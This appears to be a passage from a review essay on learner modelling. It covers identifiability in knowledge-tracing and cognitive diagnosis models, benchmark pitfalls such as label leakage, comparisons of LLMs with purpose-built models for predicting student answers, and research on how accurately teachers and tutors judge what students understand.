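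Developers can make up for scarce data by adding beliefs about which values are likely. Beck and Chang started each word's estimate as if they had already seen a few cases, such as nine children who knew the word and six who did not. The three words then needed 24, 16 and 15 encounters, but the added beliefs already included a plausible speed of learning, which makes this result less impressive. Better evidence came from word frequency, which they had not built in. Children should already know common words better than rare ones, and a word's frequency in English explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge, up from 1% before. AUC on new students rose only from 0.614 to 0.620, so predictive accuracy alone would barely have shown the improvement.

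### Fitted values that contradict their names

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that researchers had confused identifiability with another problem, "semantic model degeneracy", in which the best-fitting values contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. One example is a fit in which students without a skill answer correctly more often than students with it. Doroudi and Brunskill deliberately produced degenerate fits by fitting BKT to answers generated by other models of learning. They therefore attribute degeneracy to misspecification, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and how people learn.

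For example, suppose that all students half-understand a skill from the start. Their chance of a right answer rises smoothly, from 60% on the first question to 67% on the second and 72.6% on the third, and each answer otherwise depends only on luck. BKT has no state for half-understanding. Only one BKT setting reproduces these three averages and the share of students who get the first two questions right (40.2%). It has a slip probability of 0.05, a learning probability of 0.20, initial knowledge of 0 and a guess probability of 0.60.

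According to those values, nobody had the skill at the start and 60% of them guessed correctly. That would be absurd if the questions asked students to write out a number. The model is identifiable here, since only one set of values fits the data best, but data from another million students of the same kind would only make the researcher more certain of the wrong interpretation.

Many developers rule out implausible values in advance. Pradhan and colleagues don't allow guess or slip to exceed 0.5. Shchepakin and colleagues build their constraints into the fitting procedure to avoid spending computing time on settings they would have to reject. Such limits are sensible, but in the example they would only rule out the value 0.60. BKT still couldn't represent students who half-understand the skill, so the mismatch would distort other values instead.

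Other learner models, such as performance factor analysis, have similar problems. Performance factor analysis predicts answers from counts of a student's earlier successes and failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) notes that it often predicts better than a simpler model that counts only attempts, but that its parameters are ambiguous, partly because a long run of successes may mean that practice is working or that the student was already good at the skill. The paper proposes versions with clearer parameters, and the more interpretable models also predicted better on 27 real datasets.

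Čechák and Pelánek, in *Better Model, Worse Predictions*, criticize the common practice of comparing several models, choosing the one that predicts best and reading its parameters as evidence of learning. They used simulated students to show that this can mislead researchers, partly because the spread of skill among students distorts estimates of other parameters. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) show that a tutoring system built on wrong assumptions about learning can classify students as having mastered material when they haven't.

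### Which questions can separate skills

Cognitive diagnosis models don't track learning, but their guess and slip probabilities, and the share of students with each combination of skills, also have to come from the answers. For DINA, the model in which a student needs all the skills a question requires, Gu and Xu worked out exactly when answers are sure to determine these values. They assume that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers, and that students with the required skills do better on each question than students without them. The table of skills must then meet three conditions:

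1. For every skill, at least one question requires that skill alone.
2. At least three questions require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining questions.

If the table meets all three conditions, answers from enough test-takers will reveal every value. Otherwise, some values can remain undetermined however many people take the test.

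A ten-question test on fractions can fail even though it looks thorough, for example if one question requires only adding, one requires only rewriting fractions, and the other eight require both.

| Questions | Adding | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | yes | no |
| Write 1/2 in sixths | no | yes |
| Eight questions like 1/2 + 1/3 | yes | yes |

The test meets the first two conditions, since each skill has a question to itself and appears in nine questions. It breaks the third because the other eight questions all test both skills. Those eight can show whether a student has both skills, but not which one is missing when she doesn't. Only the two single-skill questions provide evidence about that, and two are too few to separate knowledge from guessing.

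Both settings below give exactly the same probability to every pattern of ten answers. They share a slip probability of 0.1 on the first two questions and all the values for the other eight.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, adding question | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Guess, rewriting question | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Students with neither skill | 25% | 23.3% |
| Adding only | 25% | 16.7% |
| Rewriting only | 25% | 35% |
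| Both | 25% | 25% |

The two settings give different probabilities for the same student. If a student gets the rewriting question right and the adding question wrong, and her other answers show that she lacks at least one skill, the chance that she can rewrite fractions but not add them is 80% under the first setting and 98% under the second. Gu and Xu simulated tests of this form with 200 and then 100,000 test-takers, and the larger sample did not remove the ambiguity. Replacing one of the eight two-skill questions with a second question on adding alone would remove the ambiguity, because the test would then meet all three conditions.

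A relation between the skills can sometimes provide the missing information. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) considers a four-question test with two questions on adding, two on rewriting and none on both. This test breaks the second condition, yet the answers still determine the values unless the two skills are statistically independent, meaning that students who can add are no more or less likely than others to be able to rewrite. If the skills are related, answers about rewriting also provide some evidence about adding. But when the relation is weak, the estimates improve only slowly as more people take the test.

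The same paper deals with a harder case, in which nobody knows in advance which skills each question requires. The same three conditions turn out to be necessary and sufficient to guarantee that answers reveal the table as well as the other values. For K skills, Gu and Xu put the minimum number of questions at:

K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. Eight skills need 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 questions, whereas older general results required 17. The formula is slightly off for some numbers of skills. Under the three conditions, two skills need five questions, though the formula gives four, and nine skills need 13, though it gives 14. Even a perfectly recovered table has no labels on its columns. Answers could show that questions 1, 4 and 7 share a skill, but an expert would have to look at the questions to identify the skill as addition.

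Even when these conditions are met, the diagnosis of any one student remains uncertain. Data from more test-takers improve the estimates of guessing, slipping and how common each combination of skills is, but they don't show whether a particular student guessed. With the second BKT setting, a student who gives one right answer has a 68% chance of having the skill, even if data from a million other students have established every value exactly. Changing that probability requires more evidence about that student.

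### A forgetting rate that measured difficulty

Forgetting is hard to estimate from practice records because most practice leaves little time to forget. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, studied this problem with a model in which a learner's mastery of each concept is a number between 0 and 1. Practice raises mastery, forgetting lowers it, and practising one concept can also help with another. For a single concept the rule is:

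rate of change in mastery = gain from practice × (1 − mastery) − forgetting rate × mastery

They proved that, for two concepts, the right practice schedule determines all eight of the model's values. The schedule needs a rest period and, for each concept, a period in which the learner practises only that concept, with varying intensity. During the rest, the learner gains nothing from practice, so any fall in mastery comes from forgetting. If mastery drops from 0.80 to 0.60 in ten days, the forgetting rate is ln(0.80/0.60)/10, or about 0.029 a day. Once that rate is known, practice on one concept shows how quickly the learner gains from it and how much carries over to the other. The intensity must vary because a single intensity can't distinguish a weak response to heavy practice from a strong response to light practice.

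In simulations that followed such a schedule, seven well-placed observations were enough to recover the values to within the computer's rounding error. But the proof assumes that an observer can measure mastery directly, while real tutors see only right and wrong answers. When the simulated measurements were off by 0.01, the recovered values were off by 18%, and measurement errors of 0.02 raised this to 75%.

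Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to ordinary practice records from 25,000 students on Junyi, an online learning platform, covering 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates were higher for harder topics, with a correlation of 0.83. This looks like a discovery that students forget hard material faster, but further checks showed that it was mostly an artefact:

- After they shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting, the correlation was still 0.83.
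- BKT's slip values, which have nothing to do with forgetting, had a similar correlation with difficulty (0.80).
- A model with one forgetting rate for all 39 topics predicted answers equally well.
- They simulated new answers on the students' real practice schedules, with the same true forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

According to the equation, mastery under steady practice settles at gain / (gain + forgetting rate), so a higher forgetting rate lowers the success rate. The fitting procedure can therefore match a low success rate on a hard topic by raising the estimated forgetting rate, whether or not students are forgetting anything.

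Students on Junyi did forget, with accuracy falling from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers followed a gap of a day or more, so the rest dominated the fit. Doubling the number of records would not have corrected this imbalance if the gaps were just as short.

A better schedule may not be enough to measure forgetting when the only evidence is right and wrong answers. Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 learners who followed a schedule with rests and separate blocks of practice. At first, the fitted forgetting rates had almost no relation to the true ones. When they chose learning and question values that made forgetting easier to detect, the correlation reached 0.40 after allowing for difficulty. Shuffling the answers reduced it to 0.03, which confirms that the order of answers now contained information about forgetting.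 On Junyi's real schedule, a simulation with different true rates gave a correlation of 0.25. The two simulations also used different learning and question values, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.40 doesn't measure the benefit of the schedule alone.

### Choosing what to ask

The fractions test needed a different question, and the Junyi records needed longer gaps between questions. These changes would have helped more than extra answers of the same kind.

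This is also true for a single student. Suppose a tutor estimates a 50% chance that the student has a skill, and that someone with the skill slips 5% of the time. A right answer to a true-or-false question, which anyone can guess half the time, raises the estimate to 66%. A right answer to an open question that only 5% of students could guess raises it to 95%. The student would need five right answers in a row on true-or-false questions to reach that level. If people would give the same answer with or without the knowledge, asking again adds no information. This can apply to an owner's "go ahead" as well as to a student's answer.

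The five answers count for that much only if the chance of getting each one right by luck is independent of the others. The student who thinks longer decimals are larger correctly picks 0.35 over 0.2 because of her rule, and she will also be right on every other pair where the longer decimal is larger. To detect her mistake, someone has to suspect that rule or ask a wide enough range of questions to include a pair like 0.35 and 0.4, where the rule gives the wrong answer.

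## Predicting the next answer in recorded data

Researchers usually test a learner model on answers that students have already given. They hide one answer in a student's record, have the model predict it from the earlier ones, and compare the prediction with the student's actual answer. The test needs no new data, and every model does the same task, whether it represents knowledge as a yes or no, a number on a scale or 200 unnamed numbers.

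### The standard test

For years, each research group prepared the data and scored the predictions in its own way. *PYKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a software library, pyKT, that provides a standard procedure for both. It sets aside a random 20% of students for the final test and uses the rest to train and tune the models, so the test students are new to the model, as next year's pupils would be. The model predicts each student's second answer from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The main score is AUC over all these predictions.

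A tutor that plans a whole lesson needs to predict more than the next answer. Liu and colleagues gave models the first part of a record and used them to predict the rest. The predictions improved as the models were given more of the record. The researchers also tried feeding a model its own predictions in place of the missing answers. This mostly made the results worse on programming exercises, because the predictions were poor to begin with and the errors accumulated. It helped on a set of long algebra records, because the alternative was to predict distant answers all at once.

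### Small gains since 2015

When Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing (DKT) in 2015, it beat Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) on every dataset they tried. Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports that later investigations found this advantage came mainly from scoring the two models with different metrics. They also found that good predictions didn't require DKT's ability to represent complicated patterns over time.

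A model scored on answers pooled across skills can look much better than an equally good model scored one skill at a time. Suppose students get 90 of 100 answers right on an easy skill and 50 of 100 on a hard one, and a program predicts 0.9 for every answer on the easy skill and 0.5 for every answer on the hard one. Within each skill, it makes the same prediction for every student, so its AUC is 0.5. Over all 200 answers, its AUC is 0.74 because it ranks answers on the easy skill above those on the hard one.

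By 2022, published AUCs for the same approach on the same dataset ranged from 0.709 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues tested ten neural models on seven datasets with a common procedure and found that most of the newer models did not beat the original DKT. The best model on each dataset exceeded DKT's AUC by 0.001 to 0.034.

AKT, which weights past answers by their similarity to the new question, was usually the best model. Its lead over the runner-up was 0.015 to 0.031 on the four datasets that identify both the question and its skills, but only 0.003 and 0.011 on two of the datasets without that information. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger leads to AKT's adjustment for the difficulty of each question. If they are right, much of the apparent progress in modelling students comes from better information about questions. No model scored above 0.63 on programming exercises, which the records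 describe less fully.

Khajah tried to improve BKT rather than replace it. One extension lets a student's abilities and a problem's difficulty change the model's probabilities, so that evidence from one skill can affect the forecast for another. Another uses the answers to work out which problems belong to the same skill, so experts don't have to list them. On seven of eight real datasets, the extended models came within 0.04 AUC of the best available. That is close, but 0.04 is more than DKT's largest deficit in the pyKT comparison. The extended models do give teachers a handful of named probabilities instead of tens of thousands of unnamed weights.

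### Label leakage

Some published scores were too high because the model could see part of the answer it was supposed to predict. This flaw, called label leakage, can arise when a question has more than one skill tag. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) gives the example of 4 − 2 + 3, which needs both subtraction and addition, and which we can suppose a student gets wrong.

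1. Many models work with skills instead of questions, because a dataset may contain thousands of questions but only a hundred or so skills. The software therefore turns the one answer into two rows, "subtraction, wrong" and "addition, wrong".
2. The test hides the second row and has the model predict it.
3. The first row is still in the student's history. Both rows come from the same answer, so they always match.
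4. A model that has picked up this pattern in training can copy "wrong" from the first row. The prediction counts as correct, although it owes nothing to the student's earlier work.

A working tutor could not use this trick, because neither row exists until the student has answered. Liu and colleagues found the flaw in many public implementations and measured its effect by scoring the same models with and without it. The table shows their results for DKT.

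| Dataset | Skills per question | AUC with leakage | AUC without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 1.20 | 0.826 | 0.742 |
| Algebra 2005 | 1.36 | 0.922 | 0.815 |
| Bridge 2006 | 1.01 | 0.803 | 0.801 |
| Eedi | 1.01 | 0.774 | 0.768 |

The inflation depends on how many results a model can copy from the previous row. Roughly one row in six repeats the previous row's result when questions average 1.20 skills, compared with more than one in four at 1.36 skills and about one in seventy at 1.01.

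Leakage also changed which model scored higher. On Algebra 2005, AKT was ahead of DKT with leakage (0.931 against 0.922) but behind it without leakage (0.809 against 0.815). SAINT, another attention model, fell from 0.905 to 0.666 when the leakage was removed. Separately, Liu and colleagues found that the original code for a model called ATKT mistakenly used future answers to predict the current one. After correcting this error, they could not reproduce the published results.

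Their remedy is to predict all of a question's skills at once, before any of its rows enters the history, and average the predictions. This makes the final test fair but doesn't change the training. Badran and Preisach (*KTbench*, 2024) showed that a model can still learn to copy during training and then do badly on a fair test, where there is nothing to copy. They proposed a third label, "masked", alongside "right" and "wrong". The student's mistake on 4 − 2 + 3 becomes "subtraction, masked" followed by "addition, wrong", so the model can use the result in later predictions but can't copy it from the first row to predict the second.

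Badran and Preisach (2025) reported that masking raised DKT's AUC on ASSISTments 2009 from 0.699 to 0.719. To make the problem more visible, they replaced every skill tag with two duplicate tags, which changes nothing about the students or their answers. DKT's AUC then dropped to 0.631 without masking but stayed at 0.716 with it. AKT's AUC dropped to 0.636 without masking and was 0.755 with it.

The duplicates also distorted the checks developers use to choose between versions of a model. A fair check has to run separately for each skill, which is slow, so developers tend to save it for the final test and use the leaky check until then. Compared with the original data, the duplicated data produced higher scores on the leaky check but lower scores on the fair one.

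Scores from different papers remain hard to compare. On data from the same source, ordinary DKT scored 0.754 in Liu and colleagues' fair test by question and 0.699 in Badran and Preisach's. Record length may be one reason for the difference. If software cuts every record at 200 rows, a dataset with two skills per question keeps only 100 questions for each student, so Badran and Preisach measure record length in questions instead.

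### Language models against purpose-built models

A large language model (LLM) can take the same test without training on student records. The researcher writes the student's earlier questions and results into a prompt and asks whether the next answer will be right. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues did this with records from Eedi, the mathematics platform. They trained the purpose-built models on 12,800 students and tested both those models and the LLMs on 1,600 others. Each model was given a student's first ten answers and then predicted the next 40 one at a time, making 64,000 predictions in all.

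The table gives accuracy and an F1 score, which averages how well a model identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SemKT (purpose-built, by Eedi) | 72.8% | 0.674 |
| SAKT (purpose-built) | 72.7% | 0.669 |
| DKT (purpose-built) | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Llama 1B, trained on the records | 71.0% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 |
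| Baseline | 66.5% | 0.400 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.6% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.579 |
| Llama 1B, untrained | 33.5% | 0.251 |

The purpose-built models clearly did best, but the comparison may exaggerate their lead. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the baseline as predicting each question's average success rate. However, its two scores exactly match those of a program that always predicts "right", so it apparently ignores question difficulty. A baseline that used difficulty might have come closer to 72.8%. The untrained Llama's scores match those of a program that always predicts "wrong". It often failed to answer in the required format, and the researchers counted those replies as predictions of a wrong answer, so its 33.5% is weak evidence of how well it judges students.

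GPT-4o mini was less accurate than the baseline but had a much higher F1, because it did identify some of the wrong answers. Its main fault was predicting too often that a student would answer incorrectly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the LLMs' predictions did not reflect how often students answer correctly, even when the prompt included ten results for each student.

Unlike the untrained LLMs, the purpose-built models had also been trained on how thousands of other students answered the same questions. After training on those records, Llama 1B, one of the smallest LLMs in common use, came within two percentage points of the best model. This suggests that the training data explain more of the gap than the type of model does. SemKT, which uses the text of the questions and of common misconceptions, scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than SAKT, which doesn't.

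Three of the four authors work for Eedi, which built the winning model, and the LLMs they chose were small and could answer only "Yes" or "No". The purpose-built models were also far cheaper. For 100,000 students with 40 predictions each, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the yearly cost at $1.73 for SemKT and $2,322 for GPT-4o mini, though the latter is still only about two cents per student.

*Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared DKT with Llama 3 8B on ASSISTments records. DKT had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for Llama without further training and 0.77 for Llama trained on the same records. The study used a different release of the data from the pyKT comparison and kept only questions with a single skill, so DKT could not copy answers between skills, although its score resembles the inflated one in that comparison.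 Training took 51 seconds for DKT and 198 hours for Llama, which ran on much more powerful hardware.

The researchers also checked whether each model's estimate for a skill rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. The untrained Llama's estimates moved the wrong way 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the trained one's did so 45% of the time. In one record, a student correctly answered three questions on multiplying and dividing integers, but the trained model cut its estimate to 50% after one of them.

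Hooshyar and colleagues describe DKT's updates as stable and directionally correct, yet its predictions moved the wrong way 41% of the time, a poor result even though it was the best of the three. Some of these movements may be reasonable, because a student can answer questions on other skills between two attempts at the same one. But Yeung and Yeung had already found DKT raising its prediction for a skill after a student made a mistake on it, so the fault isn't limited to LLMs.

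The prompt in this experiment put Llama at a disadvantage because it gave the number of each quiz and the name of the skill but not the question, so the model could not use its ability to read. Hooshyar and colleagues mention earlier work by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GLM-4 predicted the next answer as well as neural knowledge-tracing models did when the prompt contained detailed text.

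GPT-5, a stronger LLM, also came close to the purpose-built models on a smaller set of Eedi records. It predicted 71% of answers correctly from a student's history, with almost no time to reason and no training on the records. The best purpose-built model in that comparison, by Berthon and van der Schaar, reached 72%. The purpose-built models had only 623 students to learn from and test on, compared with 12,800 in the larger study. Purpose-built models seem to have a clear advantage when there are many records for the same questions, and little or none when there are few. The best LLMs of late 2026 are well ahead of every model in these comparisons, so we can't tell from these figures how large that advantage is now.

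### Knowledge tracing in conversation

Tutoring conversations have no answer key or skill tags, so Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, used GPT-4o to add them. They treated each tutor message as a question and the student's reply as an answer. The model labelled each reply right or wrong and listed the school mathematics standards the reply drew on.

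LLMKT is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with these labels to read a dialogue up to the tutor's latest message and estimate the student's mastery of each standard involved. The average of those estimates is the predicted chance that the student's next reply will be correct.

One set of dialogues came from 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Models such as DKT and BKT did little better than chance on these, with AUCs of 0.53 at most, because there were only 623 labelled replies across 164 standards. LLMKT reached an AUC of 0.66, so it could rank replies to some extent. But its yes-or-no predictions were 58.0% accurate, and always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 57.8%.

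LLMKT reached an AUC of 0.77 on MathDial, a larger dataset, compared with 0.64 for the best older model. GPT-3.5 simulated the students in MathDial, and Scarlatos and colleagues doubt that simulated students behave like real ones.

Errors in the labels limit how reliable these scores are. Teachers who checked a sample approved about 93% of GPT-4o's right-or-wrong labels, but on the last reply of each dialogue, only 76% of its labels were correct. In the sample that people also labelled, GPT-4o was correct 83% of the time and people were correct 86% of the time, so the task is hard for people too.

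One dialogue shows where LLMKT gets its advantage. The tutor asks what information matters for finding the point Y on a line from X to Z such that XY is three times as long as YZ. The student correctly works out that the whole line is about 12.8 units long. The tutor then asks how to use that length to find Y, and the student proposes dividing it by 3, although the line has four equal parts. LLMKT gave the first reply a 53% chance of being right and the second 33%, so both predictions were correct with a 50% cutoff. A model that saw only skill tags and past results would have had little basis for predicting the mistake.

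But the 33% is an average of numbers that are supposed to measure mastery. Between the two messages, LLMKT's estimate of the student's ability to divide a line in a given ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.35, even though the student had just answered correctly. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the estimate reflected the greater difficulty of the second question. Accounting for difficulty improves the forecast of the next answer, but the student's mastery of the skill didn't fall by nearly half between the two messages.

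Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, describe a model that separately estimates the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question. It then uses a version of the Rasch formula to turn the gap between the two into a prediction. They trained it on 1,573 real tutoring conversations from Eedi and tested it on 393 others, as well as on MathDial.

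On the Eedi conversations, the new model had an AUC of 0.653, compared with 0.649 for LLMKT and 0.562 for the best older model. On MathDial, the new model scored 0.766 and LLMKT 0.760, so separating difficulty from ability barely improved the forecasts. The best AUC for real students was about 0.65, both on Eedi and with Khanmigo, well below the 0.77 for the simulated students in MathDial.

### Describing a student's knowledge in words

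Berthon and van der Schaar's Language Bottleneck Models describe a student's knowledge in words instead of numbers. One LLM reads the student's answers and writes a short summary of what the student knows. A second LLM uses only that summary and a new question to predict whether the student will answer correctly, so a vague or mistaken summary should make the prediction less accurate. A teacher can also read the summary and correct it.

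The researchers tested the idea on simulated students whose knowledge and misconceptions they had chosen. GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers correctly when it was given a true description of the student, and 80% when it had to write the description from the student's answers. Working out what a student knows is evidently harder than predicting answers from an accurate description. Accuracy was also 5 to 10 percentage points higher when the stronger of two LLMs wrote the description and the weaker one predicted the answers than when the roles were reversed.

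GPT-5 predicted 87% of the simulated answers correctly, whether it used the full history or the summary. On the real Eedi records, its accuracy fell from 71% with the full history to 68% with the summary. Students in those records were right 68% of the time, so the summary-based predictions were no more accurate than always predicting "right". Training the second LLM on the records improved the results. With GPT-5 writing the summaries, the trained LLM had a higher AUC than all the purpose-built models.

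The summaries can show problems that a list of skill scores would not. For the simulated student who forgot to carry and failed on negative numbers and anything involving a 6, a trained model wrote that the student had trouble with subtraction when the result was negative, and with multiplying by 6 or 7. This is more useful to a teacher than a score of 0.59 for addition, but it is only partly right. The model wrongly included 7, limited the problem with 6 to multiplication and missed the failure to carry.

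### Right forecasts from wrong estimates

If the owner of the small firm approves nearly every plan, an assistant can learn to predict her next decision very accurately, but its predictions won't show whether she knows that deletion is permanent. The standard test has the same weakness, because the records contain students' answers but no true values for their skills. This is partly why Liu and colleagues recommend scoring predictions by question instead of by skill.

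On the Eedi conversations, the two dialogue models predicted answers about equally well, with AUCs 0.004 apart, but their estimates of what students knew differed. For the three most common skills, LLMKT's estimates of mastery went up and down as students practised, while the newer model's estimates of ability rose steadily. Huang and colleagues prefer the steady curves because they fit theories of gradual learning. That fit makes the curves plausible, but the prediction test provides no evidence for them.

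In one example from Huang and colleagues, a student working on a diagram of a bar gets four of five replies wrong, including the last two, yet the estimate of the student's ability rises from 0.224 to 0.628. They interpret the rise as learning with the tutor's help. The student may have learned something, but the next-answer score can't establish that because of the identifiability problem. As in the Rasch model, raising ability and difficulty by the same amount after every message would leave every prediction unchanged.

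Researchers can check the estimates themselves by using simulated students. Khajah generated answers from 50 known skills, practised one after another, and used several versions of the extended BKT to infer which problems shared a skill. One version predicted answers almost as well as a model given the true skills. But even the version best at finding skills recovered only about a third of those it could have found. When Khajah simulated answers on the practice schedules of real datasets, he found a clear tension between predicting well and recovering the true skills.

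Berthon and van der Schaar found something similar when they trained an LLM to write better summaries. They rewarded it according to how many of a simulated student's answers a second LLM could predict from the summary. During training, the predictions became more accurate than those based on GPT-4o's summaries. The summaries also became more specific and better at identifying which operations the student had mastered. But they didn't become significantly better at identifying misconceptions, and they included false ones about as often as before.

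## How well people judge what others know, and what they know themselves

Teachers and tutors make the same kind of inference as learner models, and their errors show which signs of understanding are easy to misread.

### Teachers rank students fairly well

Researchers usually measure how well teachers judge their students' achievement by correlating the teachers' ratings with test scores. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, combined 122 such studies covering 85,878 students. Most came from two earlier reviews. Hoge and Coladarci had found a mean correlation of 0.65 in 16 studies, and Südkamp and colleagues had found a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.53 in 75 later ones. Kaufmann gave larger studies more weight and found an overall correlation of 0.58.

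If teachers' ratings and students' test scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 between them means that teachers put about 70% of randomly chosen pairs of students in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Teachers did about equally well in mathematics and language. Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers did better when they knew which test's scores they were predicting.

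Kaufmann's main estimate is higher, at 0.65, because it corrects for measurement error. Inconsistency in either the tests or the ratings lowers the correlation between them. The average reliability was 0.86 for tests and 0.89 for ratings, where 1 is perfectly consistent. A rough version of the correction divides the uncorrected 0.58 by the square root of 0.86 × 0.89, which gives 0.66.

If an AI's estimates are scored against ordinary test results, the fair comparison is with the uncorrected figure for teachers, 0.58. Correcting only for errors in the tests gives 0.62, which better reflects how useful a teacher's actual rating is, since nobody can act on a rating with its errors removed. Teachers' accuracy also varies widely between studies. Even after both corrections, Kaufmann expects most studies to fall between 0.48 and 0.81.

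All these figures measure how well teachers rank students, not how accurately they judge each student's level. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues note in *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (2011) that teachers often overestimate how well a student will perform. The ratings also tend to cover a whole subject and students the teacher already knows. It is harder to judge whether a stranger has understood a single idea just after explaining it.

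### Tutors miss mistaken ideas

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested how well tutors judge what their students understand. Eleven undergraduates each taught two eighth-graders, one after the other, about the human circulatory system. Twice in each session, the student drew and explained the path of the blood while the tutor drew and explained what they thought the student believed. Equipment failures left 15 pairs to analyse.

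The researchers compared the drawings with a list of 38 correct facts. Students missed 46% of the facts, and tutors recognized 63% of those gaps. But tutors detected only 7% of the false ideas that students expressed.

The researchers also sorted each drawing into one of seven common models of the circulation, such as a single loop from the heart around the body and back. Tutors identified the student's model 82% of the time when it was the most accurate of the seven, but only 15% of the time when it was one of the other six. They assumed the most accurate model in 77% of cases. The percentages imply that tutors were right about 16 of the 30 drawings, while a tutor who always assumed the most accurate model would have been right about 17, the number of drawings in which students had that model.

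The same researchers returned to this question in 2004. According to Herppich and colleagues' summary, tutors overestimated students' correct understanding and underestimated their incorrect understanding, apparently because they judged students against their own knowledge. Tutors can notice a missing fact by comparing a student's answer with what they know, but to identify a false idea they have to work out an unfamiliar account from what the student says.

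With their second student, tutors were told to give no information and only prompt the student to explain. They then recognized 70% of the gaps, up from 54%, and 13% of the false ideas, up from none. Hearing more explanation probably helped, but practice may have helped too, because the prompted session always came second. The comparison is also small, with five pairs in one condition and ten in the other.

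Experience didn't solve the problem when Herppich and colleagues repeated the drawing task with 46 German seventh-graders, 21 of them paired with biology teachers and 25 with university biology students. The researchers scored each model of the circulation from 0 to 11 and counted 10 and 11 as correct.

| | Pupils' actual score | Tutors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, midway | 6.10 | 8.29 |
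| Teachers, at the end | 8.05 | 10.00 |
| University students, midway | 6.88 | 7.92 |
| University students, at the end | 7.84 | 10.12 |

By the end, the average tutor thought the pupil had a correct model, but the average pupil was two points short of one. The tutors' estimates also varied much less than the pupils' actual scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 against 2.69. Based on the published spreads, the correlation between estimates and actual scores was about 0.32 midway and 0.17 at the end. These tutors were therefore poor at judging which pupils understood more, as well as how much pupils understood overall, although each tutor saw only one pupil and had no classmates for comparison.

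At the end, the tutors' average squared error was about 12, whereas giving every pupil the group's average score would have produced an error of about 7. The tutors didn't know that average, but the comparison shows how little they had gained from discussing 59 sentences about the circulation with the pupil, one at a time.

The tutors nevertheless became more confident, rating their own accuracy at 2.33 on a four-point scale for the midway estimate and 2.93 for the final one. The more confident teachers made smaller errors (correlations of −0.47 and −0.56), but the university students' confidence had no significant relation to their errors.

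Tutoring can work even when tutors misjudge what their students know. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues describe one-to-one tutoring as very effective, and they consider explanations that credit much of its effect to the student's own work or to the interaction. A tutoring program's good results are therefore weak evidence that it accurately judges what its students know.

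### "Do you understand?"

Tutors can try to find out what students understand by asking them. In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) analysed transcripts of 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on difficult topics from a research methods course. Questions such as "Do you understand?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students said yes 57% of the time, said no 7% of the time, and didn't answer the rest of the time.

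The researchers then correlated students' questions and answers with their exam scores and course grades.

| What the tutor could observe | Correlation with exam scores | Correlation with course grade |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions the student asked | −0.22 | −0.34 |
| Share of answers that were complete | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52 | −0.49 |
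| Share of "yes" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Share of "no" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The quality of students' answers to questions about the material was the most reliable sign of what they understood, and the quality of their own questions was less useful. Students whose questions were more often about causes, reasons and procedures did better in the exam (a correlation of 0.44), but such questions came up only about five times a session.

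Tutors could learn almost nothing from a student's "yes" to "Do you understand?" Students who got A's on the exam said yes 46% of the time, and the weakest group said yes 52% of the time. If a tutor thinks a student is equally likely to belong to either group, a "yes" should lower the chance that the student is an A student from 50% to 47%. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, so the safest conclusion is that the tutor shouldn't change the estimate at all.

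Students with higher exam scores answered "No" more often, though with 27 students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69. Person and colleagues suggest that stronger students are better at noticing what they don't understand. Politeness may also matter, since telling a tutor "I don't understand" can sound like a complaint about the explanation.

The study can't show how often a particular "yes" was false, though its conclusion tends to obscure this. It compared how often students generally said yes with their overall achievement, and only 10% of the exam questions covered material from the sessions. A weak student might have truthfully said yes to an easy explanation, and a strong student might have truthfully said no to a hard one. Still, the tutors couldn't tell true yeses from false ones without asking something else.

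### The curse of knowledge

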